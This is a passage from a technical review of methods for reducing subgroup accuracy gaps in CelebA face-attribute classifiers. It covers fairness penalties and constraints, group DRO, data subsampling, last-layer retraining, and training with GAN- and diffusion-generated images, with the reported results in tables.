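Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) responded to Cherepanova and colleagues in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* with a method that avoids both obstacles. They train a ResNet-18 in the ordinary way, freeze everything except the last layer, and then train a new last layer with a fairness penalty on 1,569 images from each of the four subgroups. One layer has too few weights to memorise these 6,276 images, so the model still performs unequally across subgroups on the training data, and the penalty can reduce that gap. Each training step uses all the images,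 so there is no batch noise.

They averaged the results for blond hair over twenty runs. The gap is the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates.

| What they trained | Training gap, in points | Test gap, in points | Weighted test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, with penalty | 0.0 | 49.9 | 91.4% |
| Last layer, unbalanced data | 30.8 | 32.7 | 91.3% |
| Last layer, balanced data | 10.0 | 20.7 | 90.8% |
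| Last layer, unbalanced data, with penalty | 17.7 | 15.3 | 90.1% |
| Last layer, balanced data, with penalty | 3.1 | 10.7 | 89.2% |

The first row again shows penalties failing in large networks. The other rows show that retraining the last layer on balanced data produced much of the improvement, and the penalty then halved the remaining gap. In a further experiment, retraining almost any other single block of layers on the balanced data also worked.

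Balancing the data so that all subgroups are the same size also corrects for a flaw in the penalty formula that Mao and colleagues take from the earlier paper. As printed, the formula divides the number of missed positives for each sex by the number of people of that sex, rather than by the number who are blond. The ordinary networks of Hooker and colleagues missed 19% of blond women and 63% of blond men. At the training set's rates of blond hair, those misses make up 4.6% of all women but only 1.3% of all men. Women would therefore count as the worse-served group under the formula, and the penalty would push the network to miss more blond men.

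The balanced set contains every blond man outside the test set, so none were left for validating the choice of settings. A difference of a few points between variants may therefore reflect tuning, but a fall from 50 points to 11 is too large for tuning to explain.

### Equal answers through inferred sex

A penalty on demographic parity stays active even in large networks. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) found that the harder they pushed a network to predict "yes" at equal rates across groups, the more accurately they could read sex or race from its internal features. Adversarial training tries to make these attributes harder to read from the features.

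A network has a simple reason to do this. To call women and men attractive at the same rate, it can recognise who is a man and lower the bar for him. Lohaus and colleagues built a network that does so openly, with one output $f(x)$ for the target and another, $g(x)$, for sex. They then merged the two into a single score:

$$r(x) = f(x) + c\,g(x) + d$$

Let $g$ be 1 for men and 0 for women, with $c = 1.2$ and $d = 0$, and suppose the classifier answers "yes" for any score above zero. A man with $f(x) = -0.5$ gets a final score of $-0.5 + 1.2 = 0.7$ and a "yes", while a woman with the same $f(x)$ gets a "no". This construction closely matched the decisions of networks trained with existing fairness methods. Subtracting the sex output from a fair network also recovered an accurate, unfair one.

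Lohaus and colleagues conclude that such networks treat people differently because of sex or race and would probably violate US law in many settings. One possible defence is that the ordinary score is biased. If labellers held men to a different standard of attractiveness, a man and a woman with the same $f(x)$ may not be equally attractive, and the adjustment could correct an error. The finding concerns demographic parity, so it does not show that a classifier with equal error rates has to work this way.

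### Constraints instead of penalties

More recent work replaces the penalty with an explicit limit. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, minimise the average loss on condition that each group's loss $L_a$ stays within $\delta$ of the mean over the $m$ groups:

$$\min_\theta L(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad -\delta \le L_a(\theta) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{b} L_b(\theta) \le \delta \ \text{ for every group } a$$

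A limit is easier to interpret than a penalty weight, because $\delta$ is the amount of inequality allowed, but it is harder to enforce when each training step uses only a sample of the data. The benchmark compares three recent approaches. The switching subgradient method checks the constraint on a sample, then takes a step to reduce either the loss or the violation. SSL-ALM uses Lagrange multipliers, with an extra term that keeps the weights close to their recent average. Stochastic Ghost solves a small optimisation problem for each of four samples and combines the answers, and it can require large batches. None of the three has a proof that it works for networks of this kind. All of them need enough examples of every group, so the benchmark draws equal numbers from each.

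The experiments use US census tables, not images. In one, a small network used 17,917 Oklahoma records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, with white and non-white people as the groups. On new records, SSL-ALM lowered a measure of the equalized-odds gap from 0.155 to 0.108 and raised the error from 20.9% to 22.3%. An ordinary penalty reached 0.141 with an error of 21.1%. The switching method did slightly worse than unconstrained training on both measures. In a second experiment with five groups, the penalty could match the constrained methods, but only after a search for the right weight.

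The same team's *humancompatible.train* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) packages SSL-ALM and the switching method for PyTorch. After the usual command that updates the network, the user adds a second command to update the multipliers. The demonstration again predicts income from census records, but limits how far each marital-status group's rate of positive predictions may differ from the overall rate.

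In the Oklahoma experiment, the unconstrained network misclassified 18.6% of its training records, so there was a difference between groups for the constraint to reduce. A large network that fits every CelebA training label would meet such a constraint automatically, even if it misclassified most of the blond men in the test set.

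## Training with reweighting, worst-group objectives and last-layer retraining

Some methods keep the ordinary loss but change how much each image counts, whereas fairness penalties add a comparison between groups to the loss. The reweighting keeps the 1,387 blond men from being outweighed by the other 161,383 training images. The usual test is the blond-hair task, scored by worst-subgroup accuracy. Most teams get between 41% and 48% with ordinary training.

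### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Sagawa and colleagues replace the average loss with the loss on whichever subgroup has the highest one. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss on subgroup $g$ for a network with weights $\theta$, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_g q_g\, L_g(\theta)$$

where the subgroup weights $q_g$ are never negative and add up to one. The two sides are equal because the weighted sum is largest when the worst subgroup has all the weight. The method is called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. The right-hand side leads to an algorithm that shifts the weights gradually:

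```
give each of the four subgroups the weight q = 1/4
for each training step:
    pick a subgroup g at random and draw an image from it
    multiply q[g] by exp(eta * loss on that image)
    divide all four weights by their sum
    move the network a small step against q[g] * (gradient of the loss)
```

In practice, each step uses a batch of images. Suppose the loss is 2.0 on blond men and 0.1 on the other three subgroups, and $\eta$ is 0.1. One update of all four weights raises the weight on blond men from 25% to 29%, and ten updates raise it to 69% if the losses stay the same. As the network improves on blond men, their loss falls and the weights shift more slowly. An older version of the algorithm gave the worst subgroup outright priority at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable.

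With standard settings, group DRO made no difference on CelebA. As with the fairness penalties, the network fitted all its training images, which left no worst subgroup to favour. Group DRO helped only when the network was prevented from fitting them all. To do this, Sagawa and colleagues tried making the penalty on large network weights a thousand times stronger than usual, and also tried stopping training after a single pass through the data. The table gives worst-subgroup accuracy in per cent.

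| Setting | Ordinary, training images | Ordinary, test images | Group DRO, training images | Group DRO, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 50 passes | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| Strong weight penalty | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| One pass | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |

Under either restriction, training accuracy on the worst subgroup became a good predictor of test accuracy. A restricted network has to make some errors, and ordinary training leaves them among blond men, where they hardly affect the average. Regularisation alone therefore made ordinary training worse for this group.

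After a search over penalties and stopping points, group DRO reached 88.9% accuracy on blond men, the worst-served subgroup, compared with 47.8% for ordinary training. Average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 92.9%. On the official test set, that means about 74 more blond men classified correctly and roughly 470 more mistakes on everyone else. The worst-served subgroup does better, so this isn't levelling down, but whether the gain justifies the added mistakes depends on what the classifier is for.

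Accuracy also drops more between training and test images for small subgroups. Sagawa and colleagues allowed for this by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each subgroup's loss, where $n_g$ is the subgroup's size and $C$ is a tunable constant. With the strong penalty, this raised worst-subgroup accuracy from 86.7% to 87.8%, or two more photographs classified correctly.

Group DRO tolerates imperfect groups fairly well. One experiment replaced "Male" with "Wearing Lipstick" and added four attributes, such as "Eyeglasses" and "Oval Face", that had little to do with the problem. With the resulting 64 subgroups, Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups.

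### Fixed weights and discarded images

A simpler approach is to fix the weights in advance so that all four subgroups count equally. In the same search by Sagawa and colleagues, this approach classified 83.3% of blond men correctly, about ten fewer men than group DRO. That gap could be due to chance, but there is also a theoretical reason to expect some difference. Equal weights need not give equal losses, because some subgroups are harder to fit, and for deep networks there may be no fixed weights whose best solution is also the best for the worst subgroup.

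Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested whether more elaborate methods improve on simply balancing the data. They balanced it by reweighting, which draws images from rare categories more often, or by subsampling, which discards images until all categories are the same size. The categories were either the four subgroups or just the two hair classes, and balancing only the classes requires no group labels. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each combination five times, and selected the best one by worst-subgroup accuracy on the validation set.

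The last column of the table shows how much computation it took to train the selected network to its best point, measured in passes over the full training set. It is calculated from the reported number of epochs and the size of each training set.

| Method | Group labels in training | Worst-subgroup accuracy | Full passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 79.7 ± 3.7% | 40 |
| Subsampling by hair colour | No | 79.9 ± 3.3% | 12 |
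| Reweighting by hair colour | No | 82.9 ± 2.2% | 19 |
| Just Train Twice (described below) | No | 75.6 ± 7.7% | over 31 |
| Reweighting by subgroup | Yes | 84.3 ± 1.8% | 6 |
| Subsampling by subgroup | Yes | 85.6 ± 2.3% | 0.3 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 ± 1.1% | 15 |

The most surprising result is that ordinary training reached almost 80%, over 30 points more than in the other studies. Its five best combinations of settings all scored above 75%. It used the standard loss function, so the gain must come from the settings, the stopping point or some detail of the implementation. If other teams can reproduce this result, tuning an ordinary network for its worst subgroup can achieve most of the improvement credited to group DRO.

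The three methods that use group labels in training did not differ significantly on CelebA. Subsampling keeps only 5,548 images, 3.4% of the training set, and the selected network processed fewer images in total than it would have in one pass over the full set. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either these benchmarks are too easy or the reweighting methods make poor use of the data that subsampling discards.

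Subsampling also depends less on regularisation. When the team considered only networks with a weak weight penalty and no early stopping, average worst-subgroup accuracy across CelebA and three other datasets fell by 1.5 points for subsampling, 10.3 for group DRO and 12 for reweighting by subgroup. This fits the earlier account of memorisation, because sex no longer predicts hair colour in the training images after subsampling.

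Discarding data can help even in a linear model. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) analyses a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points. A large subgroup tends to contain more extreme points than a small one, and these extreme points push the boundary towards the small subgroup. Cutting all subgroups to the same size removes this imbalance. The proof requires data in which extreme values are fairly common.

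### A separate output for each sex

Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, keep all the images but give the network two final layers, one trained only on women and the other only on men. The layers below are shared. For a new photograph, the program adds the two scores, so it doesn't need to know the person's sex:

$$s(x) = s_{\text{women}}(x) + s_{\text{men}}(x)$$

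Everyone in a training group has the same sex label, so sex cannot help that group's final layer tell blond from non-blond. But the base rate of blond hair differs between the groups. With no evidence from the picture, the women's layer would start from a 24% chance of blond hair and the men's layer from 2%. Averaging the two layers' scores gives everyone the same starting point, about 7.5%.

The team trained a ResNet-50 on 39 CelebA attributes and measured average precision on 34 of them, weighted so that women and men counted equally among the "yes" images. Separate outputs for women and men raised average precision from 74.7% to 76.3%. Using only the layer for the person's own sex gave 73.8%, probably because that brings back the unequal starting points. On the validation set, every attribute for which one sex supplied more than 80% of the "yes" images benefited, and blond hair is well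 above that level. But the paper gives no worst-subgroup accuracy for blond hair, so its results don't show how the method compares with group DRO.

Plain oversampling of the rarer images did better still, at 77.6%. But separate outputs did better on an artificial task with ten kinds of object, where 95% of the training images of each kind were either all in colour or all in grey. They reached 92.0% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for oversampling and 88.5% for ordinary training. Wang and colleagues suggest that oversampling works when the groups look alike and the dataset is large, and that it overfits when a few rare images have to represent a group that looks very different.

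### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that a network trained in the usual way already extracts the features it needs but combines them badly. They train a ResNet-50 this way, then replace its last layer with one fitted to held-out images, with equal numbers from each subgroup. The methods described so far assume instead that the whole network has to learn differently.

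On CelebA the held-out images come from the validation set. It has 182 blond men, so a sample balanced across the four groups has 728 images, fewer than the 2,048 features the network produces for each image. A penalty that sets many of the new layer's weights to zero limits overfitting, and its strength is the only setting to tune. The team chose the strength using half of the validation set, then refitted the layer on ten balanced samples from the whole set, all containing the same 182 blond men, and averaged the results.

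Retraining the last layer raised worst-subgroup accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3% and lowered average accuracy from 95.3% to 91.3%. Only the last layer changed, so the earlier layers must already have represented blond hair on men. This is evidence against one explanation for the original failure, that 1,387 examples are too few to learn what a blond man's hair looks like.

Kirichenko and colleagues found the same result on Waterbirds, where networks rely on the background to identify birds. When the test images had a plain grey background, an ordinary network's worst-subgroup accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, which almost matched that of a network trained on balanced data.

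The new layer should be trained on images that the network has not memorised. Kirichenko and colleagues report clearly worse results when they reuse training images. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) compares subsampling, oversampling and reweighting as ways to balance the new layer's training data, and finds that the choice matters for Swin-Tiny, a small image network of a newer design than ResNet.

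The network also still represents sex after retraining. *BiasFlow* (2026) notes more generally that high worst-subgroup accuracy does not prove that a network's internal features do not encode the protected attribute. The bias may return if someone reuses the features for another task and fits a new last layer on unbalanced data.

### When most images have no group label

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) use a network's mistakes in place of group labels. They train an ordinary network briefly, before it can memorise the exceptions, and list the training images it gets wrong. Then they train a second network on a dataset in which each listed image appears many times. In classifying blond hair, worst-subgroup accuracy rose from 47.2% to 81.1%, but average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 88.0%, a much larger drop than with group DRO.

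The list contained 94.7% of the blond men, but they made up only about 9% of it. The reported proportions imply that about three quarters of the list were blond women. The second network therefore mostly saw extra blond people of both sexes, which is close to what reweighting by hair colour does without a first network. In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, reweighting by hair colour scored 82.9% and Just Train Twice scored 75.6%, though the Just Train Twice score varied a lot between runs.

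Both methods still rely on group labels for choosing their settings. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy on the validation set instead, the worst-subgroup accuracy of Just Train Twice dropped to 40.6%, lower than that of their ordinary network. Idrissi and colleagues found that every method they tried lost worst-subgroup accuracy without group labels in the validation set, by between 10 and 24 points on average over four datasets.

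A small labelled validation set may be enough for tuning. Liu and colleagues cut theirs to a twentieth of its size, 993 images, and still got 82.2% worst-group accuracy. A random set of that size has about nine blond men, so one photograph can change the worst-group validation score by about 11 points. Researchers can use such a set to tell a setting that fails from one that works, but not to reliably pick the better of two good ones.

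Jung, Chun and Moon (2021), in *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels*, consider training sets where only some images have a group label. They train a second classifier on the labelled images to predict the groups of the rest. If its confidence is above a threshold, they accept the prediction. Otherwise they draw a label at random, using the group proportions among labelled images with the same target label.

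Random labels sound wasteful, but they have a useful property. By Bayes' rule, the share that an image $x$ contributes to group $a$'s rate is

$$P(x \mid a, y) = \frac{P(a \mid x, y)\,P(x \mid y)}{P(a \mid y)}$$

For a randomly labelled image, $P(a \mid x, y)$ equals $P(a \mid y)$, so the two cancel and the image counts equally towards both groups. The image therefore does not affect the gap between them, but its target label still helps to train the classifier.

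Errors in predicted labels matter most for rare subgroups. Suppose a classifier identifies sex correctly for 98% of blond people. It would label about 460 of the 22,880 blond women as men, and a quarter of the people it labeled as blond men would be women.

Jung and colleagues combined their predicted group labels with three existing fairness methods and tested them on blond-hair classification, with true group labels for between 1% and 100% of the training images. They measured the gap between the sexes on a balanced test set, so the results can't be converted to worst-subgroup accuracy. Training only on the labelled images worked badly when labels were scarce. Giving the remaining images random group labels kept accuracy high but lost much of the fairness. Accepting every predicted label worked better, and applying the confidence threshold was usually better still.

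The threshold helped most on UTKFace, where the task was to predict age equally well for four ethnic groups. With 10% of the group labels, the group classifier was right only 78% of the time. For one of the fairness methods, Jung and colleagues report a largest gap of 27.3 points with the threshold, 35.8 when they accepted every group prediction, and 24.0 with full group labels. They chose the strength of each fairness method by its gap on validation images, so those images also needed group labels.

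### What each method costs

Labels are the larger expense for most of these methods. The table counts group labels for the official training and validation sets, assuming the hair labels already exist.

| Method | Group labels for training | Group labels for tuning | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 162,770 | 19,867 | Up to 5% more per pass |
| Reweighting by subgroup | 162,770 | 19,867 | As ordinary training |
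| Subsampling by subgroup | About 27,000 would do | 19,867 | 3.4% of a full pass per epoch |
| Separate outputs | 162,770 | 19,867 | One extra output layer |
| Reweighting by hair colour | None | 19,867 | As ordinary training |
| Just Train Twice | None | 19,867, or 993 in one test | Two networks, longer passes |
| Last-layer retraining | None | 19,867, which also train the layer | One ordinary network, then a quick fit |
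| Partly labelled groups | From about 1,600 | Validation labels too | An extra group classifier |

Subsampling doesn't require labelling the whole training set, because an annotator has to check the sex of only the 24,267 blond people and then enough others to find 1,387 non-blond men and 1,387 non-blond women. By the same reasoning, last-layer retraining would need about 3,500 labels for its balanced samples. At five seconds per image, labelling 3,500 images takes about five hours, compared with 226 hours for the whole training set.

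Searching for good settings multiplies the computation. The comparison by Idrissi and colleagues used 50 combinations of settings with five runs of 60 epochs each, which comes to 15,000 passes over the training set for group DRO. The same search for subsampling takes the equivalent of about 510 passes. Just Train Twice needs the most computation per epoch because its second network trains on an enlarged dataset. Its list of mistakes has roughly 14,000 images, and repeating each one 50 times would make the dataset about five times as large.

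Last-layer retraining takes by far the least compute to tune, because the program computes the network's features once and then fits only a linear model in each trial. It is the obvious method to try first for anyone starting with an ordinary network and a few thousand group labels. Subsampling is the alternative if the training images have group labels.

### The best results so far

The leading worst-subgroup accuracies on the standard task lie just below 90%. Kirichenko and colleagues collected these figures in their 2022 comparison:

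| Method | Group labels used | Worst-subgroup accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread Spurious Attribute | Validation set, for training and tuning | 89.8 ± 1.3% | 92.8% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | Validation set, for tuning | 88.8 ± 0.9% | 89.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation set, for training and tuning | 88.3 ± 1.1% | 91.3% |

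Spread Spurious Attribute uses the labelled validation images to predict group labels for the training set. Correct-n-Contrast, like Just Train Twice, uses a first network's behaviour to find likely exceptions. It then trains a second network with a contrastive loss.

More recent papers have made the most progress when group labels are missing. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) starts from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, and trains only 4,096 additional weights. With CLIP's ResNet-50 version, it beat the previous best method without group labels by 17.4 points on CelebA and was competitive with methods that use them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) extends group DRO to changes within a subgroup, such as when blond men in the test set look different from those in training. It performed clearly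 better than other methods under such changes and about as well as the leading methods on the standard test set.

Results can differ a lot between setups. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports large gaps between its ResNet-50 results and published worst-subgroup accuracies. The paper cautions that the two are not directly comparable, because its results come from refitting only the last layer, on features from a deliberately simple training setup, and measuring accuracy on its own pooled evaluation set.

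The order of the entries in the table means little, because the top and bottom entries differ by 1.5 points, which is three of the 180 blond men. At this level of accuracy, the standard error from sample size alone is 2.3 points.

These results also help answer the open question of how many men labelled blond are not blond. A network with a worst-subgroup accuracy of 88.9% classifies at most 11.1% of non-blond men as blond. If a share $e$ of the men labelled blond were ordinary non-blond men with a wrong label, the network's accuracy on that subgroup could be no higher than $(1-e) + 0.111\,e$. An accuracy of 88.9% therefore requires $e$ to be at most about one eighth. This limit doesn't apply to labelling errors that a network can learn, such as a tendency to label light brown hair blond, but it makes it unlikely that random errors account for half of the subgroup.

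## Training with generated and augmented images

Reweighting gives images of blond men more influence in training but adds no new ones, and a large network can memorise the few in the training set. Zietlow and colleagues attribute the gap between groups to variance, a part of the error that usually falls as a training set grows larger and more diverse. They therefore argue that more varied images should help more than reweighting. An image generator might supply these images when nobody can collect more photographs.

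A generator trained on CelebA has no more images of blond men to learn from than the classifier does. But its training images include many thousands of blond women and non-blond men, and it may be able to combine the women's hair colour with the men's faces.

### Generating a fairer dataset

The early studies used generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN has a generator, which turns a list of random numbers called a latent vector into an image, and a discriminator, which learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

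Sattigeri and colleagues designed their Fairness GAN to replace the whole training set. Its generator takes a sex and a latent vector and produces a face and a target label. An extra part of the discriminator tries to predict the sex from the label alone. The generator learns to prevent this, which pushes the generated data towards demographic parity. A second version does this only for images with a generated "yes" label, to promote equal opportunity.

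They trained classifiers for "Attractive" on the generated images and tested them on real ones:

| | Real training images | Parity version | Equal-opportunity version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women labelled attractive, missed | 12.1% | 18.2% | 21.2% |
| Men labelled attractive, missed | 42.2% | 40.7% | 43.7% |
| Gap, in points | 30.1 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Overall error | 20.2% | 29.1% | 26.6% |

The equal-opportunity version is a clear case of levelling down, since the classifier missed attractive people of both sexes more often. The parity version helped men slightly, but still narrowed the gap mostly by missing attractive women more often.

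### Flipping sex in latent space

Ramaswamy and colleagues add generated pairs of faces to the real photographs, where the faces in each pair differ in sex but share a target label. They use a single GAN for all targets, trained on CelebA's training set with 512-dimensional latent vectors.

They generated 10,000 faces and labelled them with classifiers trained in the usual way. They then fitted two linear boundaries in latent space, one for the target and one for sex. Each boundary has a unit normal vector ($w_t$ for the target, $w_g$ for sex) and an offset ($b_t$ or $b_g$). A latent vector $z$ has the target score $w_t \cdot z + b_t$ and the sex score $w_g \cdot z + b_g$, and the sign of each score gives the predicted label.

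For each random $z$, the method looks for a partner $z'$ with the same target score and the opposite sex score:

$$w_t \cdot z' = w_t \cdot z, \qquad w_g \cdot z' + b_g = -(w_g \cdot z + b_g)$$

Many vectors meet both conditions. The one closest to $z$ differs from it only along the two directions, so $z' = z + \alpha w_t + \beta w_g$. The first condition gives $\alpha = -\beta\,(w_g \cdot w_t)$. Substituting this into the second gives $\beta$, and with it the formula

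$$z' = z - 2\,\frac{w_g \cdot z + b_g}{1-(w_g \cdot w_t)^2}\,\big(w_g - (w_g \cdot w_t)\,w_t\big)$$

Suppose a generated blond woman has a sex score of −1.5, where positive means male, and $w_g \cdot w_t$ is −0.3 because blond hair is rarer in men. The formula moves her latent vector 3.3 units in the male direction. That step alone would lower the blond score by 1, so the formula also moves the vector 1 unit in the blond direction. The sex score becomes 1.5 and the blond score does not change.

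Ramaswamy and colleagues added 160,000 such pairs to the real training images because they found that average precision levelled off at about that number. The table shows their results before and after adding the pairs, averaged within each of their three classes of attributes.

| Attribute class | Average precision | Equal-opportunity gap, in points | Bias amplification, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
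| Inconsistently labelled | 66.3 → 65.2 | 21.5 → 16.5 | 2.1 → 0.5 |
| Gender-dependent | 78.6 → 77.8 | 25.7 → 23.4 | 2.3 → 1.6 |
| Gender-independent | 83.9 → 83.0 | 16.7 → 13.9 | 0.3 → 0.0 |

The gaps narrowed in all three classes, but most of each gap remained. The gap shrank by 1.0 point for blond hair and 8.2 for earrings, but grew by 3.3 for arched eyebrows. Gender-dependent attributes improved more when the method used a separate target direction for each sex, which cut their average gap on the validation set from 21.4 points to 17.2. This makes sense if the labellers applied different standards to men and women.

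The benefit comes from the pairing, not from having more images. Training with full pairs gave an average gap of 16.1 points on the validation set. Training with only the first image of each pair gave a gap of 19.7 points, which was worse than using no generated images. The random faces have the same correlations as CelebA, and these may be stronger.

The results were less encouraging in a controlled test, in which the team repeated its "High Cheekbones" experiment with generated pairs, training a new GAN on each set of images. The gaps were 6.6 points when the sexes had equal shares of the "yes" images, 19.4 when one sex had 70% and 32.9 when it had 90%, all within two points of the gaps from ordinary training. Simply reweighting the real images gave a far smaller average gap, 5.7 points against 16.7, although average precision was about two points lower.

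Zietlow and colleagues retested the method with a different GAN on 13 of the gender-independent attributes. The average gap in true positive rate between the sexes fell from 12.5 points to 9.1 because the rate for the better-served sex fell from 73.9% to 70.4%. The rate for the worse-served sex stayed at about 61.3%.

The method needs very few sex labels. In a test on four attributes, the average gap was 11.1 points with ten labelled images and 9.6 with the whole training set, a difference within the margin of error.

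### Interpolating between neighbours

SMOTE, an older method for tabular data, creates a new data point on the line between an existing point and one of its neighbours. Averaging the pixels of two photographs would produce a double exposure, so g-SMOTE, the version by Zietlow and colleagues, interpolates in the latent space of a GAN. An encoder converts real photographs into latent vectors.

The program picks a photograph, finds its nearest neighbours in latent space among images with the same target label, and chooses a few of them at random. It then draws a random point from the region between their vectors $z_1, \dots, z_k$:

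$$z_{\text{new}} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_j z_j, \qquad \lambda_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_j = 1$$

The GAN turns $z_{\text{new}}$ into a face, which receives the label its neighbours share. This assumes that any point between the latent codes of several blond people also produces a blond face.

Adaptive sampling is a way to choose which faces to generate. After each training step, the program tests the classifier on held-out images, finds the group with the worst results, generates images of that group and adds them to an extended training set. Each new batch comes from either the original or the extended set, with a fixed probability. Because the program uses held-out images, it can still identify the group with the worst results after the classifier has fitted all its training images.

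The next table gives averages over 32 target attributes, with the four subgroups as the groups to protect.

| Training images | Method | Accuracy | Worst-subgroup accuracy | Equal-opportunity gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160,000 | Ordinary | 87.37% | 61.74% | 21.99 |
| 160,000 | g-SMOTE | 87.27% | 61.84% | 21.91 |
| 160,000 | g-SMOTE with adaptive sampling | 85.77% | 68.06% | 12.27 |
| 10,000 | Ordinary | 85.65% | 62.16% | 19.41 |
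| 10,000 | g-SMOTE | 85.16% | 63.54% | 19.12 |
| 10,000 | g-SMOTE with adaptive sampling | 84.91% | 64.36% | 13.25 |

On the full training set, the generated images alone made almost no difference. The 6.3-point gain appeared only when adaptive sampling directed them to the worst subgroup. No run applied adaptive sampling to real photographs, so the same gain might be possible without a generator. With 10,000 images, g-SMOTE alone gained 1.4 points, which fits the idea that variety matters more when data is scarce.

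Adaptive sampling uses held-out images to guide training, and the team also picked each network's best result on held-out images, so the method's measured advantage may be somewhat inflated.

When the groups were just women and men, adaptive g-SMOTE with 10,000 training images raised worst-group accuracy only slightly, from 85.68% to 85.93%, while the equal-opportunity gap grew from 23.18 to 25.00 points. Accuracy for the worse-performing group can rise because the classifier makes fewer false positives, even if it finds no more true positives in that group.

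### Balancing more than sex

Li and Abd-Almageed (2022), in *CAT*, found that training on equal numbers of women and men still left an average equal-opportunity gap of 23.4 points over nine attributes. The images also have to be balanced within each target label. For example, CelebA's training set has 68,261 men, of whom 1,387 are blond, while a random sample of the same number of women would include about 16,500 who are blond.

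CAT (controllable attribute translation) generates the missing combinations. People first mark which faces in a small generated set, the "seeds", have the attribute. The program then searches the seeds' latent vectors for positions that seem to control the attribute. A position qualifies if all seeds with the attribute have similar values there, or if every seed with the attribute has a value clearly different from that of every seed without it. To make a new random face blond, the program replaces its values at those positions with values from a blond seed and labels the resulting image blond.

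The similarity test is loose. The paper models latent values as standard normal, and two independent values from that distribution differ by less than the threshold, $2\sqrt{2}$, about 95% of the time. With few seeds, many irrelevant positions would therefore pass. The paper reports that results hardly changed for thresholds between $\sqrt{2}$ and $2\sqrt{2}$.

| Training images | Average precision, nine attributes | Gap, nine attributes | Average precision, blond hair | Gap, blond hair |
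|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs balanced by sex | 74.7 | 23.4 | 92.0 | 10.8 |
| Resampled photographs | 68.8 | 9.4 | 87.0 | 4.3 |
| Latent-space pairs | 72.6 | 19.3 | 90.6 | 3.6 |
| CAT | 72.6 | 8.4 | 92.1 | 3.5 |

CAT reduced the average gap by about as much as resampling did, and its average precision was nearly four points higher. This is better evidence for using generated images than the g-SMOTE results, because the comparison includes a method that balances real photographs.

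### Diffusion models

More recent studies use Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model trained on captioned images from the internet. Its training images include blond men who are not in CelebA, so it can add information that a GAN trained on CelebA alone cannot.

In *From Fake to Real* (2024), Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer trained a classifier on balanced generated images and then on real, biased photographs. In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025), Basu, Gupta and colleagues measured a worst-subgroup accuracy of 68.9% for this method on blond hair. Training the whole network in the second stage can bring the bias back, so Basu and colleagues retrained only the last layer. With images generated from plain prompts such as "photo of a male person with blond hair", their version reached 76.4% on the same measure.

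They also adapted Stable Diffusion to CelebA. They sorted each subgroup into 20 clusters of similar images, fine-tuned a copy of the model on each cluster, and generated 5,000 images per subgroup. Worst-subgroup accuracy rose to 84.1%, and had already reached 83.9% before the classifier trained on any real CelebA photographs.

Mixing the generated and real images in one training run gave only 48.3%, about the same as ordinary training. Basu and colleagues suspect that a mismatch between the two kinds of image is the cause. If the network can tell them apart, it can keep using signs of sex to classify the real photographs.

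Generated images helped most when some groups had almost no real examples. In a version of CelebA where 99.9% of the training images showed blond women or non-blond men, group DRO fell from 88.9% to 27.2%, while the clustered method reached 81.8%. There were too few blond men to fine-tune on, so the team prompted models fine-tuned on blond women to produce men. Training with images from plain prompts reached 77.1%, which suggests that most of the advantage came from what Stable Diffusion had learned before fine-tuning.

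Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) use no sex labels in *SAGE*. They cluster the blond and non-blond images separately and teach Stable Diffusion a new prompt word for each cluster. They then generate about as many images as the training set contains, favouring small clusters, and train a ResNet-50 on the real and generated images together. Finally, they retrain its last layer on a small generated set with equal numbers of images from each merged group of clusters.

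On average, 98.2% of the images in a cluster show the same sex. This doesn't prove that blond men have their own clusters, because they are so rare that placing all of them in mostly female clusters would lower the average by less than a percentage point.

| Training on real images, plus | Worst-subgroup accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.6% |
| Generated images from generic prompts | 44.1% |
| Generated images favouring small clusters | 49.8% |
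| Last layer retrained on generated images | 79.5% |
| Both of the last two (full SAGE) | 85.7% |

The full method lowered average accuracy from 95.5% to 90.1%. Most of the gain came from retraining the last layer, for which 752 generated images were enough. Luo and colleagues also retrained the layer on real images, with the same clusters and counts, and got only 69.0%. But those images came from the training set, which the network had already fitted, and Kirichenko and colleagues had found that reusing training images works badly. So the comparison doesn't show whether the generated images helped because they were generated or because they were new to the network.

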